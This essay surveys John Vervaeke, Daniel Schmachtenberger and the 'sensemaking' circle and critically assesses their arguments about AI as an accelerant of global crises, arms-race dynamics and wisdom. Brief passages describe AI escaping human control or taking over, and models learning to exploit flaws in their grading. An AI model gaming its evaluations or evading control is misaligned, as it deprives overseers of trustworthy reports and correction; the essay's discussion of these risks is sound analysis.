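# John Vervaeke, the sensemaking and metacrisis thinkers, and AI risk

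## The sensemaking and metacrisis thinkers, and Vervaeke's place among them

John Vervaeke is a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto. He argues that modern Western societies suffer from a "meaning crisis", in which people have lost the practices, communities and worldview that once cultivated wisdom and gave them a sense of connection to the world. Since 2019 he has appeared in films and podcasts alongside a loose circle of theorists, entrepreneurs and broadcasters, among them Daniel Schmachtenberger and Jordan Hall. They hold that the great dangers of the present, including ecological breakdown, nuclear war and artificial intelligence, share common causes, and that treating them one at a time will keep producing new ones. The circle has no settled name, but people call it the "sensemaking web" or the "liminal web".

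Vervaeke joined this group late in his academic career. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he earned a doctorate in philosophy at Toronto in 1997 and taught there on temporary contracts for about twenty years before getting a permanent lectureship in 2014. In July 2020 he became an associate professor in the teaching stream, a track for faculty whose main duty is teaching. The HowTheLightGetsIn festival's speaker page, *John Vervaeke*, also lists him as director of the university's cognitive science programme and of a Wisdom Studies Laboratory. He studies attention, insight, mindfulness and flow (complete absorption in a task), and how they relate to wisdom. The central idea in this research is relevance realization, the process by which a mind ignores most information and picks out what matters.

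His wider reputation comes from "Awakening from the Meaning Crisis", a 2019 series of YouTube lectures that follows Western thought from the axial age, the centuries around 500 BCE that produced Greek philosophy and Buddhism, to the present day. Vervaeke had already addressed the crisis in *Zombies in Western Culture* (2017), written with Christopher Mastropietro and Filip Miscevic. The book treats the popularity of zombie stories as a symptom of the crisis: zombies cannot speak, drift without aim and move in crowds that never become communities. Vervaeke also came to the subject of AI independently of his new associates, and in October 2018 he gave a talk at Toronto's Centre for Ethics titled "Why the creation of A.I. requires the cultivation of wisdom on our part".

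### Rebel Wisdom, Schmachtenberger and Hall

The circle's main meeting place was Rebel Wisdom, a British media platform. Its founders were David Fuller, who had worked at Channel 4 News for ten years and made documentaries for Channel 4 and the BBC, and Alexander Beiner, a writer and meditation teacher. Erik Haines, quoted in the P2P Foundation Wiki's *Rebel Wisdom*, dates the founding to late 2017 and the launch to 2018. He also ties the channel's early identity to its coverage of Jordan Peterson, the Toronto psychologist who became famous in those years. Fuller and Beiner believed that the established press could no longer make sense of events and that long, open conversations might.

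Rebel Wisdom reported that in 2019 it released 83 films, drew almost four million views and, in November, passed 100,000 subscribers. Penguin's author page for Alexander Beiner later put the number of subscribers at a quarter of a million. The business also sold memberships, retreats and an online course called Sensemaking 101. Vervaeke and Schmachtenberger were among the course's teachers, and it had more than a thousand alumni by June 2021.

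During the pandemic, Bret Weinstein and Heather Heying, two biologists who had been guests on Fuller's channel, began claiming that Covid vaccines were dangerous and hosting guests who said the same. Fuller considered them friends, but in August 2021 he published a long investigation of those claims. Rebel Wisdom released its last podcast episodes on 28 September 2022 and announced a London festival, "the Last Campfire", for 5 November. In Other Life's *How the Intellectual Dark Web Ended with David Fuller*, an interview from after the closure, Fuller argued that "heterodoxy", the culture of dissident online commentary in which his channel had developed, had exhausted itself. He and his host also discussed audience capture, the pressure on broadcasters to say whatever their followers reward. The same worry had come up in the channel's last month, when Fuller interviewed the technology critic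 Tristan Harris about how social media affects the people who make a living from it.

The circle continued after the channel ended. Life Itself's *John Vervaeke and Thomas Hübl join Rebecca Henderson at the Second Renaissance* advertised Vervaeke as a speaker at an online conference on the metacrisis in December 2025.

Schmachtenberger, whom Rebel Wisdom introduced as an "evolutionary philosopher", studies "civilization design", or how societies might perceive and decide better. In 2019 he was also director of research and development at Neurohacker Collective, a supplements company. He later founded the Consilience Project with the education theorist Zak Stein. In *War on Sensemaking V*, he presented the project as an attempt to repair a society's capacity to understand its own situation. Hall, formerly Jordan Greenhall, is a technology entrepreneur. He became known for "Deep Code: Situational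 Assessment 2017", an essay written after Donald Trump's election. It described American political conflict as closer to a revolutionary war than to politics as usual.

### Sensemaking, meaning crisis, polycrisis, metacrisis

The circle uses "sensemaking" to mean how people and societies work out what is true and what matters. The term was already used in the study of organisations, but the circle adopted the meaning Schmachtenberger gave it in *War on Sensemaking*, a film that Rebel Wisdom released on 19 August 2019 and followed with several sequels.

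He first distinguishes three properties of a message. It is truthful if it matches what the speaker believes, true if it matches a reality that others can check, and representative if it gives the listener a fair picture of the whole. A body of information can have the first two and lack the third. Schmachtenberger's example is medical research. A company can patent a synthetic molecule but not a natural one, so money goes into large trials of synthetic drugs and very little goes into trials of herbs. Even if every published trial were sound and every author honest, a reader of the literature would still get a skewed view of what works.

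Schmachtenberger sees the underlying problem as a conflict between what speakers and listeners want. A seller wants the buyer to purchase a product even if another would suit them better, and a large company can use market researchers, psychology and AI to influence a customer who has thought about the choice for only a few minutes. People also mislead out of kindness, as when they endorse a friend's book that they think is wrong. Schmachtenberger uses the phrase "information ecology" because he sees misleading others for gain as a kind of pollution, which harms everyone who depends on shared information much as a factory's waste harms the people around it. Since technology makes human choices more consequential while the information behind them gets worse, he compares humanity to someone running faster and faster through a wood while going blind.

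Vervaeke's meaning crisis concerns a different loss, since a person might be well informed and still feel that nothing matters and that they belong nowhere. He is talking about meaning *in* life, which has to do with connection and belonging, and he distinguishes it from the meaning *of* life. Rebel Wisdom linked the two ideas in its notes to Schmachtenberger's film, saying that "what is meaningful is connected to what is real". That is more a slogan than an argument, but it explains why a lecturer on wisdom and a theorist of information came to look like colleagues.

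The remaining two terms, polycrisis and metacrisis, are easy to confuse. Schmachtenberger distinguished them in *The Psychological Drivers of the Metacrisis*, a September 2023 conversation with McGilchrist and Vervaeke. A polycrisis is a set of global crises that interact, so that one crisis, or a solution to it, can worsen another. The metacrisis is those crises together with the underlying dynamics that cause them.

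His illustration starts in 1945, when nuclear weapons first made it possible to destroy civilization quickly. The response was mutually assured destruction (each side's certainty that an attack would bring its own ruin), together with the Bretton Woods financial system and the rest of the post-war order. The superpowers did not fight a nuclear war, but he argues that the same order helped create a supply chain across six continents and exponential growth in an economy that extracts materials, uses them and throws them away. That growth drove humanity past several planetary boundaries, the limits that the Stockholm Resilience Centre has proposed for things like species loss and chemical pollution. The centre's update that month found that humanity had already crossed six of the nine.

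So far this is a polycrisis. Calling it a "metacrisis" adds the claim that a common cause produced both the bomb and the overshoot, and will keep producing similar dangers. Schmachtenberger named several candidates: incentives that reward people for pushing costs onto others, arms races, the way tools reshape their users' minds, and human psychology itself. The post-war example doesn't support this added claim. It shows a solution to one problem feeding another, which could happen even if the two problems had separate origins. With so many candidate causes, and proposed starting points ranging from stone tools to the Industrial Revolution, the metacrisis is closer to a programme of inquiry than to a hypothesis. Schmachtenberger partly conceded this when he left open whether the fault lies in human nature or only in how societies have conditioned it.

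### How Vervaeke entered the circle, and how he differed from it

Vervaeke joined this circle through Peterson. His first two films with Rebel Wisdom, "Jordan Peterson & the Meaning Crisis" and "Flow States and Wisdom", came out on 12 April 2019, and the channel introduced him in the notes as Peterson's colleague in the Toronto psychology department. On 7 June, it released a dialogue between Vervaeke and Hall. According to Rebel Wisdom, they discussed the meaning crisis, the nature of sensemaking and what each found compelling in the other's thought.

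In a second dialogue on 1 August, the two men compared Hall's "simulated thinking", roughly reciting ready-made responses instead of thinking, with Vervaeke's work on "bullshit", philosophers' term for speech made without regard for truth. They connected both to the archaeologist Joseph Tainter, who argued that societies collapse when added complexity takes more resources than it yields. By the end of the year Vervaeke was a regular, and in November 2021 the channel announced a documentary to show newcomers to his work where to start.

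Vervaeke shared his hosts' distrust of purely propositional knowledge, meaning knowledge you can state in a sentence. Someone who has read every book on swimming may still be unable to swim. Vervaeke adds three other kinds of knowing: knowing how to do something, grasping a situation from a particular point of view, and the knowledge that comes from living inside a role or relationship. Rebel Wisdom likewise promised to engage "intellect, body, and intuition", and Schmachtenberger urged listeners to train their intuition along with their logic and to notice which one a thought came from.

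They also shared a faith in dialogue, though perhaps for different reasons. Schmachtenberger argues that the world's problems are too much for one brain to hold and that nobody can safely hand the work to experts whose reasoning they cannot check, so people need relationships in which they can think together without the usual distortions. Vervaeke's interest draws on Socrates. In essays with Mastropietro he develops *dialogos*, a form of conversation meant to change the participants as well as their opinions.

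Unlike the others, Vervaeke had an academic research programme. His refereed publications range from a 2012 paper on relevance realization in the *Journal of Logic and Computation* to studies of how scientists who operate a Mars rover together come to feel present on the planet. This research gives his vocabulary a discipline that Hall's lacks. It lends less support to the idea of a meaning crisis, because most of the papers deal with narrower questions about cognition. His sweeping account of Western history rests chiefly on the lectures, the zombie book and a few essays.

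The other difference is scale. Schmachtenberger looks for remedies in incentives and institutions, while Vervaeke looks to what individuals and small communities do every day. He recommends an "ecology of practices", a set of exercises such as meditation and dialogue that correct one another's weaknesses and so reduce self-deception. He has taught meditation on YouTube, and in 2022 he joined the faculty of a Rebel Wisdom course on embodiment and flow.

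### The charge of empty talk

The most common complaint against the circle is that its talk is abstract, refers mostly to itself and cannot be tested. Chris Kavanagh, a cognitive anthropologist, and Matthew Browne, a psychologist, made this complaint on their podcast *Decoding the Gurus*. They were criticising "Making Sense of Sensemaking", a conversation lasting two hours and forty minutes between Hall, Schmachtenberger and Jamie Wheal, a writer on flow. Rebel Wisdom had advertised this "emergent conversation" with questions such as "What is coherence and how can we develop it?" In *Making Sense about Making Sense of Sensemaking*, Kavanagh and Browne compared defining the term to "trying to staple a jellyfish to a wall". They made particular fun of Hall's view that nobody can simply be told what sensemaking is.

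The mockery has a serious point. If only participants can grasp an idea, outsiders can't tell a deep remark from an empty one, and no observation could count against the idea. Other ideas popular in the circle have the same weakness. Speakers use "complexity" in different senses without saying so. Many also draw on developmental schemes such as Ken Wilber's Integral theory, which ranks individuals and whole cultures by level of consciousness but leaves it unclear what would show that someone had been placed at the wrong level. Vervaeke took no part in the conversation that Kavanagh and Browne attacked. He coins terms as freely as the others in the circle, but he has had to define the main ones for journal referees.

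Schmachtenberger had given the best reply two weeks before Rebel Wisdom released that conversation to the public. He said in *War on Sensemaking* that some subjects can't be reduced to sound bites, and that a broadcaster who assumes audiences can't follow anything longer helps keep them that way, because attention, like a muscle, grows under load. He granted that some people deliberately make things sound technical as a power game to win deference, but said he didn't want such deference.

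This is a good defence of length and difficulty, but it does not excuse vagueness. Schmachtenberger's own film contains examples of both difficulty and vagueness. His distinction between true, truthful and representative information is demanding, but anyone can apply it to a newspaper. He also says that roughly half the articles in famous medical journals turn out within five years to be mostly inaccurate, but he names no study, so a listener would not know where to start checking.

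Fuller responded to the critics by hosting Kavanagh on Rebel Wisdom for more than an hour and a half in March 2022. He put to him the objections that people raise against *Decoding the Gurus*, and published a long written analysis alongside the conversation. Fuller's pandemic films are better evidence that the circle could be specific when it chose to be. For one on the drug ivermectin, he interviewed an advocate, an epidemiologist who had examined the data, and an emergency doctor. For another, he had a virologist and a proponent of the laboratory-leak theory debate the origin of Covid-19 point by point. Those disputes concerned trial data and viral genomes, so a guest could be shown to be wrong. The thesis that all the world's crises spring from a common source contains far fewer specific claims for an opponent to challenge.

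## AI as one part of the metacrisis

Schmachtenberger gives his fullest account of AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (2023), a three-and-a-half-hour conversation with Nate Hagens on Hagens's energy and ecology podcast, The Great Simplification. Hagens, a former college teacher, describes the world economy as a "superorganism" in which people, companies and states all pursue profit, nobody directs the whole, and together they need more energy and materials every year. The two men discuss what AI would do to such a system.

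Schmachtenberger said AI differs from the other dangers in the metacrisis, such as engineered pandemics and pollution, because it is "an accelerant to all of them", since armies, governments and companies can all use it to pursue the goals they already have. He thought an AI that set its own goals and escaped human control would also be a risk in its own right, and that the world was moving towards such an AI much faster than towards safety.

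### Power and competition

The argument starts from the growth of human power. Earlier societies could ruin soils and forests only in their own regions, while industry and the atomic bomb put the whole planet at risk. Schmachtenberger puts synthetic biology and AI in the same class as the bomb. He also thinks people have been lucky that those who want to kill at random have seldom had the skill to do it on a large scale, and that cheap, capable tools remove this protection. The claim about power is plainly true of nuclear weapons, but for AI it was a forecast in 2023, and he gave no probability for it.

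His next premise is that no group can forgo a powerful technology without falling behind rivals who adopt it. Suppose that a people who revere the buffalo refuse to castrate, yoke and whip one to pull a plough. Their neighbours do use buffalo to plough, so they grow more food, raise more children, survive more bad winters and win when the two groups fight. Schmachtenberger concludes that a technology which gives an advantage becomes "obligate", meaning that everyone has to adopt it or something comparable. This is the arms-race dynamic, in which each rival adopts a dangerous technology because the others might, though all would prefer restraint. The circle also calls it "Moloch", after the god to whom parents in the Bible sacrifice their children. Schmachtenberger discussed AI under that name with the former poker champion Liv Boeree in Civilization Emerging's *Misalignment, AI & Moloch*.

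He admits that history did not match the plough story exactly anywhere. Rivals have to match each other only where nobody can enforce an agreement, as another of his examples shows. If some people work seven days a week, they get ahead and everyone else has to follow, unless a law forbids work on the Sabbath and punishes it harshly. Within a country, police and courts can stop loggers from felling a national forest. No such authority exists between countries, and each side has to wonder whether the other is secretly breaking the agreement.

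Schmachtenberger saw the same pattern among AI companies. OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit devoted to safety, partly because they worried about DeepMind's lead, and it became a commercial competitor. Some of its staff then left to found Anthropic, also for the sake of safety, but took $300 million from Google and entered the race too. He also called OpenAI a wholly owned subsidiary of Microsoft, which was wrong, as Microsoft was a major investor. He thinks markets favour such outcomes. A company that focuses on the opportunities reaches customers before one that studies the risks, and it can spend its revenue on lobbying. Anyone who concludes that the product should not exist has nothing to sell. Good intentions did not keep these companies out of the race, but their history doesn't show whether they could have stayed out.

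### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Schmachtenberger compares AI with nuclear weapons mainly by what each makes possible. AI can help its owner design drones and medicines, which a bomb cannot, and it can also help with propaganda, better bombs and the chips that run the next AI. Military planners call a technology "dual-use" if it has both civilian and military applications, and he calls AI "omni-use". A program that searches a chemical database for drugs can also search it for poisons. Developers who build a tool for one good purpose therefore make many other purposes easier to achieve for everyone who can get hold of it.

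In the conversation with Hagens, Schmachtenberger says that it is hard to check whether rivals are keeping an agreement, whatever the technology. He does not make the common further claim that AI is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. There is some reason to think AI might even be easy to monitor. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) pointed out that just as a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, an advanced AI model needs specialised chips, and few organisations have enough of them to build one. Inspectors could in principle count chips and visit data centres.

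One proposal for keeping the peace depends on this visibility. The safety researcher Hendrycks, the former Google head Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Wang (2025) describe a regime they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which any state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals can sabotage only the projects they notice, so the threat works only if large projects are hard to hide. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues also fear that AI systems skilled in hacking or virology will spread to rogue actors.

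These positions are compatible, because training a model and using it are different activities. A handful of companies train the most advanced models, in enormous buildings. A finished model is a file, and once it is released or stolen, others can run copies on far less equipment. An inspector who counts chips learns little about what those users are doing. Since Schmachtenberger is mostly concerned with use, the concentration of the industry weakens the idea of an unstoppable race more than it weakens his claim about acceleration.

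The nuclear comparison can also mislead about the kind of harm to expect. *Today’s AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, warns against equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack, because this encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. Its title likens AI to nuclear winter instead of nuclear war. Nuclear winter is a better comparison for AI as an accelerant, since much of the damage Schmachtenberger describes would come indirectly, through markets.

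### How AI could open a mine

The last premise is that AI speeds up whatever the economy already does, including the harm. Schmachtenberger's best example is a mining company that has land where the ore costs slightly too much to find and extract. The company uses AI to interpret seismic and radar data, learns where the deposits lie and saves on exploration. The software works as intended and nobody means any harm, but the land is now profitable to mine, so a forest becomes a mine. The same reasoning applies to oil, where a tool that makes each well cheaper and more efficient can still increase the amount of carbon that people burn.

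Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed it in steam engines. If efficiency improves by 10 per cent and extra demand offsets 6 or 7 points of that, the world still saves energy, and Hagens calls the effect a rebound. If extra demand offsets more than 10 points, total use rises, and he calls it a backfire. By his figures, energy efficiency has improved by 36 per cent since 1990, while energy use has grown by 63 per cent.

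Those figures do not show which of the two AI will cause. Population and incomes also grew after 1990, and would have pushed up energy use even if engines had never improved. Demonstrating a backfire would require an estimate of how much oil or ore companies extracted because of AI, compared with how much AI saved elsewhere. Schmachtenberger has given no such estimate. He returned to the subject in July 2024, saying in The Great Simplification (2024) that 92 per cent of oil companies had major contracts with AI firms. He named no source, and the share of companies with contracts would not show how much extra oil they extracted. He did say that he was no expert on energy figures, and asked listeners who knew better to correct him.

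In the same conversation he placed the mine within a ranking of AI's environmental effects. He thinks the electricity, water and metals that data centres consume matter least, though most public debate is about them. In his view, the use of AI in extractive and polluting industries matters more, and the general economic growth that AI brings matters more still, because people who earn more from software or finance spend the money on things that take energy and materials to make.

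Hagens agreed about the direction but expected energy shortages to interrupt the process sooner. He compared AI to a wider straw in a milkshake, which empties the glass faster without adding much to it. Schmachtenberger replied that better sensors and melting ice would also open new reserves in the Arctic and Antarctica. If so, the oil would last longer and the planet would get hotter. Their disagreement matters for planning a response, because Hagens expects physical limits to provide some of the restraint that Schmachtenberger thinks people will have to impose themselves. Schmachtenberger suggested, for example, an international rule that every new megawatt of renewable power must replace a megawatt from fossil fuels. Hagens doubted this could work unless people also agreed to use less.

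### Whose goals a model serves

AI researchers use "alignment" for the problem of making an AI pursue the goals people intend. The mining software has no alignment problem in this sense, because it does exactly what the company wants. Schmachtenberger argues that developers build a model to serve their organisation, which has narrow goals of its own, such as security for an army or profit for a public company. A perfectly obedient model would pursue those goals more forcefully. He therefore concludes that only a group that already had the goal of "the thriving of all life in perpetuity" could build an AI aligned with it, and that rival companies and states cannot safely build increasingly general AI.

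Schmachtenberger says that any list of targets given to the model will leave out something that matters, even if inequality, carbon emissions and further measures are added to economic output. A powerful enough optimiser, he says, may destroy whatever is missing.

But narrow goals don't always lead to unsafe products. Aircraft makers and drug companies also answer to shareholders, yet regulators require them to show that their products are reasonably safe before selling them. Schmachtenberger wants the same burden of proof for AI. He cites leaded petrol, which governments restricted only after it had done enormous harm to people's intelligence, and argues that some harms from AI will be impossible to reverse. If regulation can make profit-seeking companies build safe aircraft, AI companies don't need pure motives either, as long as someone can check their work and stop them. Schmachtenberger's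 stronger point is that no regulator has this power over rival states.

Creating one brings its own danger, which Schmachtenberger addresses with his idea of the "third attractor". An attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into, and he thinks the world is drifting towards one of two. In the first, competition continues and catastrophes multiply. In the second, which is dystopian, an authority becomes strong enough to prevent the catastrophes, but nobody can restrain it. For example, a central AI system that tracked every resource might make polluters pay the true cost of what they do, but it would also be a single point for corruption or capture. The third attractor is a future that avoids both outcomes. He had explored the idea in two long films in August 2022, beginning with Rebel Wisdom's *In Search of the Third Attractor Part 1* (2022).

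He described it to Hagens as a new way for people to make decisions together, with enough global coordination to prevent disasters and enough checks and balances to prevent tyranny. Computers would support it much as the printing press supported democracy. This is a criterion for judging solutions, and he has no design that meets it. He called putting it into practice "a real, real tricky thing". The criterion can still rule out some plans. One country winning the race and then forbidding everyone else to compete would fail, because nobody could check the winner. Mutual sabotage avoids a single ruler, but it leaves the great powers in a permanent contest that one mistake could turn into a war.

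### Fixing the training or fixing the race

Many researchers think the danger comes mainly from how developers train models. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has warned for years that AI systems could take control away from people. Such researchers commonly worry that developers reward models for high scores rather than for helping people, so models learn to exploit flaws in the grading.

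In both diagnoses, a powerful optimiser pursues a measure that stands in for what people want, but they differ over whose measure is at fault. If Christiano is right, a well-meaning charity could still train a model that turned against it. On Schmachtenberger's account, a company could solve that problem completely and still cause harm by selling the obedient model to an oil firm. Someone who accepts Christiano's diagnosis would begin with how developers reward and test models, so that developers could catch cheating before giving a model more power. Schmachtenberger would begin by slowing the race and changing what developers answer to.

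What to do first depends partly on how soon an AI takeover could happen. Nobody can rebuild the world economy in a few years, so if a takeover is close, most of Schmachtenberger's reforms would come too late. He partly accepts this. He recommends the warnings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that an AI much smarter than people would probably kill them. He also wants governments to slow AI development first and settle the long-term answers afterwards. Competition between companies limits how long each can test a model before a rival releases one, so even people who worry only about training have a reason to care about the race.

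### Whether rivals can hold back

In 2024 Schmachtenberger softened his account of the race. He said that those far behind may have to compete, but those in front could offer their rivals an agreement, much as the winner of a war can be generous. He dismissed as "gibberish" the argument that nobody can stop and that the only safe course is to win. He thinks the leaders make this argument because they expect to win and would rather not share power.

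An agreement among the leading developers might limit their models' capabilities, and let a company pass each limit only after it had shown adequate safeguards. Few organisations have the chips to build such models, so only a few would need to join the talks. Schmachtenberger thinks rivals can accept restraint once each sees that winning would ruin it too, which is how he understands nuclear deterrence. He also complains that people spend a great deal on arms races and almost nothing on working out how to end them.

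The companies would still have to agree on what to measure. They might choose perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Schmachtenberger's worry about measures would then apply, because a limit based on one number gives every company a reason to make its models more capable in ways the number does not capture. An agreement between firms in one country would also leave out governments and developers elsewhere, so it would not settle whether rival states can trust each other.

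The speed of AI development makes all of this harder, because governments usually take years to negotiate a treaty. Jim Rutt, a retired technology executive who hosts another of the circle's podcasts, spoke with Forrest Landry about the risks of AI in March 2023. Rutt remarked that the seventeen days since their last conversation felt more like a century (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of EP 183*).

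### What could count against the theory

A theory that traces every crisis to shared causes can easily be made to fit whatever happens. If AI companies race, the arms-race dynamic explains it. If they hold back, Schmachtenberger can reply that their leaders always had the power to do so. If the people who build AI disagree with him, he can attribute their disagreement to motivated reasoning, and he has called their industry the most extreme case of it he has seen. He may be right about many of them, but a person's motives for holding a view do not show that the view is false.

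Some parts of the argument are easier to test. Schmachtenberger insists on global figures, because a country can improve its own record by importing goods made in dirtier ways elsewhere. He says decades of climate policy have not even slowed the growth in fossil fuel use. If global use fell for many years while AI spread and the economy grew, without the binding laws he considers necessary, that would be strong evidence against his claim that AI in the service of markets must speed up the damage.

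The idea of a common cause is harder to test, but it suggests that treating dangers one at a time will fail because each cure will bring on another crisis. The ozone layer does not fit this prediction well. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, nearly every country gave up the chemicals that were destroying it, even though their industries competed. Many manufacturers switched to substitutes that turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which looks like the pattern Schmachtenberger describes. But the old chemicals had generally warmed the planet even more, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase down the substitutes too. Governments made progress on both problems through ordinary treaties, while leaving the economic system that had produced those problems largely unchanged.

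## Vervaeke's argument that AI is a problem of meaning and wisdom

Vervaeke begins his account of AI with how a mind decides what to pay attention to. He thinks that any agent clever enough to cope with a complicated world can also fool itself, and that people keep this tendency in check by cultivating wisdom. In his view, modern societies have largely forgotten how to do so, just as they are building machines that may need wisdom as well. His argument has four premises:

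1. Every intelligent agent has to ignore most of the information around it, so greater intelligence does not protect it from self-deception.
2. Wisdom does offer protection, but people acquire it through practices that a community and a shared worldview support.
3. Modern Western societies have lost much of that support, and this loss is the meaning crisis.
4. A machine can become wise only if it cares about what is true and good, and it would have to learn this from people who are wise themselves.

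Anyone who accepts all four should expect a society in a meaning crisis to build machines that are powerful and foolish.

### Why a mind has to ignore things

Vervaeke explained relevance realization with a game of chess in "Problem Formulation", lecture 27 of "Awakening from the Meaning Crisis" (2019). If a player has about 30 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts 60 turns, there are 30⁶⁰ possible games, or about 4.2 × 10⁸⁸, which is more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. A player can't work by rejecting the bad games, because they would have to look at each one first. Good players consider a few promising moves and never think about the rest. Vervaeke regards this ability as the core of intelligence.

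Players manage it with heuristics, rules of thumb that improve their chances without guaranteeing a win. Vervaeke's examples include controlling the centre of the board and bringing the queen out early, though chess teachers usually advise against the second. A player who follows such rules looks harder at some parts of the board and neglects others. A strong opponent can notice this, keep the player busy in the centre and win at the edges. Vervaeke said he had recently done this to someone.

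Problems outside games are harder because nobody has laid out the moves. A student taking notes has to write down what is relevant, and no list of instructions can settle what that is. People can also fail because they have framed a problem badly. Lesser, in *Problem solving and combinatorial explosion*, transcribes Vervaeke's account of a puzzle that asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are cut off. In one experiment, a participant with mathematical training spent at least 16 hours and 81 notebook pages on calculations without finding the answer. The dominoes cannot fit, because each must cover one black square and one white one, and removing two corners of the same colour leaves unequal numbers of each. The participant could see the colours but had treated them as irrelevant.

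The puzzle also counts against Vervaeke's claim that, for practical purposes, certainty requires a search through every possibility, because a two-line proof solves it with certainty and without any search. Navigation software likewise finds the shortest route without listing all the routes. His point holds for problems like chess, where nobody knows such a shortcut, and for finding a good way to frame a problem.

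Vervaeke connects overlooking something with deceiving oneself through salience, the degree to which something grabs attention. In his talk "Solving the Meaning Crisis" he described an advertisement for alcohol that shows gorgeous, happy people in a bar. Viewers know that bars aren't like that, but they buy the drink anyway because the advertisement makes it stand out. People can do the same to themselves, because whatever they attend to becomes more salient and so draws more of their attention. In *Meaning at Risk in the Age of Automated Information Processing*, Vervaeke concludes that nobody can remove this bias without also destroying the ability to cope with the world.

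The chess example proves that a limited mind will sometimes overlook what matters, but not that more intelligent minds do so as often as others. The best chess programs fall into far fewer traps than people do. Vervaeke therefore needs separate evidence that intelligence does not bring wisdom. Keith Stanovich, a psychologist whose work he uses, found that intelligent people are about as likely as anyone else to favour evidence for their own side. This finding is enough to support the modest claim that intelligence alone won't make anyone wise.

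How relevance realization works is less certain. In Vervaeke's theory, the mind keeps balancing opposite risks, such as fitting its past experience too closely and fitting it too loosely. David Chapman, a writer on meaning whose doctoral thesis dealt with a similar problem in AI, thinks this account is probably wrong. But in a comment in his newsletter, Meaningness, he agreed that relevance realization is central to human life and that no general method can do it, since people would need a further method to apply the first. Vervaeke's argument about AI depends only on the points Chapman accepts.

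### The 2023 video essay

In April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, Vervaeke responded with a nearly two-hour video essay, "AI: The Coming Thresholds and The Path We Must Take". He was joined by Ryan Barton and Eric Foster, two colleagues from his foundation. Vervaeke discussed the science of AI, then its philosophical and spiritual importance, and warned that humanity faced a *kairos*, a decisive moment, perhaps the greatest in history.

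On the scientific side, Vervaeke argued that no AI can escape trade-offs, a point that the blog New Savanna highlighted that month. For example, no one can focus closely on a detail and keep the whole in view at the same time. A faster computer could do more of both, but it would still have to divide its effort, and the best division changes with the situation. If he is right, engineers cannot build an unbiased machine.

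His philosophical argument rests on a distinction between intelligence, which is a capacity, and rationality, which an agent has to learn. "Don't try and code into them rules and values," he advised. *Meaning at Risk* gives the reasoning, which he borrows from the philosopher Harold Brown. Being kind to a child is different from being kind to a student or a stranger. A programmer could add a rule for each case, but each rule would need further rules for when to apply it, so eventually somebody has to use judgement.

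This is a good argument against writing out ethics as a list of instructions. But developers of large language models mostly train them on examples and on people's ratings of their answers, which gives the models some sense of when a rule applies. The argument also doesn't show that rules are useless, since a surgeon with excellent judgement should still obey a rule against operating drunk.

Vervaeke wanted people to ask, "What would it be for these machines to flourish for themselves?" The question changes the usual aim of alignment, because a machine that could flourish would have interests of its own, and people might owe it something. He feared that the first to push for AI with a body would be the pornography industry and the military, which have little reason to ask what is good for the machine.

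Finally, he said that AI ultimately calls for a theological response. He returned to this theme in The Integral Stage's *SOUL OF A.I. #5*, where he also expressed distrust of both apocalyptic and utopian claims about AI. He does not seem to be asking programmers to become religious, since he says elsewhere that he isn't trying to convert anyone. Religions matter to him because most societies kept their practices for cultivating wisdom there, along with a shared idea of what most deserves people's care. But a developer could agree with all of this and still not know how to train a model accordingly, partly because religions disagree about what deserves care.

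### The evidence for a meaning crisis

When Vervaeke asks his students where they go for information, they hold up their phones. When he asks about knowledge, they hesitate and usually say science. When he asks where they go for wisdom, they fall anxiously silent. He thinks they half know that they lack something, though they may also go quiet because it is an odd and rather personal question for a professor to ask.

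In "Solving the Meaning Crisis" he offered a more striking figure, from a 2019 national survey in which 80 per cent of people in the UK felt that their lives were meaningless. Gary Stogsdill, in *Meaning in Life*, traced it to Yakult, a probiotic yogurt drink company, which surveyed 1,500 people. According to The Sun's *Nine in ten young Brits believe their life lacks purpose* (2019), 89 per cent of those aged 16 to 29 said their life lacked purpose or meaning, compared with 55 per cent of the over-60s. The trade magazine Grocery Trader reported the overall result more mildly, saying that 80 per cent admitted they "sometimes" felt their lives lacked purpose. Many people who are generally content could agree with that. Yakult's PR manager used the results to promote *ikigai*, a Japanese idea of what makes life worth living.

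The survey therefore gives Vervaeke almost no support. Stogsdill goes further and argues the opposite, because UK residents rated their satisfaction with life at 7.7 out of 10 that year. This doesn't follow, as people can be satisfied with a comfortable life and still find it pointless. He also suggests that long meditation practice has made ordinary life seem less real to Vervaeke. Even if it had, that would not show how the rest of the population feels.

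Better surveys give a mixed picture. YouGov's *Does life have meaning?* reports that 59 per cent of Britons think life has a meaning and 26 per cent think it has none, but this question is closer to the meaning *of* life, which Vervaeke sets aside. Psychologists who measure meaning *in* life tend to find that it is common. His best evidence comes from young people. In a December 2022 Harvard survey of Americans aged 18 to 25, 58 per cent said they had recently experienced little or no meaning in their lives, according to New Humanist's *Therapists need to do more to help the many people today*. The Metasophist's *How many people think life is meaningless?* cites an OECD study in which 52 per cent of British 15-year-olds said they had found a satisfactory meaning in life, compared with 71 per cent in Switzerland and Austria.

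Vervaeke defines the crisis as a progressive loss, but none of these figures compares the present with the past. Young people may find less meaning than their grandparents because something has gone wrong in the last fifty years, or because people find more meaning as they age. To tell which, researchers would have to ask people of the same age the same question over several decades.

He also points to loneliness, a decline in the number of close friends, and the pull of video games, which give players clear rules, a purpose and a way to see that they are improving. Some evidence links meaning to friendship. University of Bristol's *Social connections and health are key to meaning in life* describes a study of more than 3,300 young adults in which those with more support from others felt more meaning, although either could be the cause. Vervaeke also counts the popularity of mindfulness and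 Stoicism as a symptom of the crisis. But if the loss of such practices and their return are both symptoms, it is hard to see what a recovery would look like.

### Whether anything was lost

Some critics agree that many people feel adrift but dispute the reason. In Rovere and Vernon (2025), Mark Vernon says people today face an excess of opposing meanings and can't tell which path to take. They would still need wisdom to choose. For AI, this would mean developers have too many values to pick from, rather than none.

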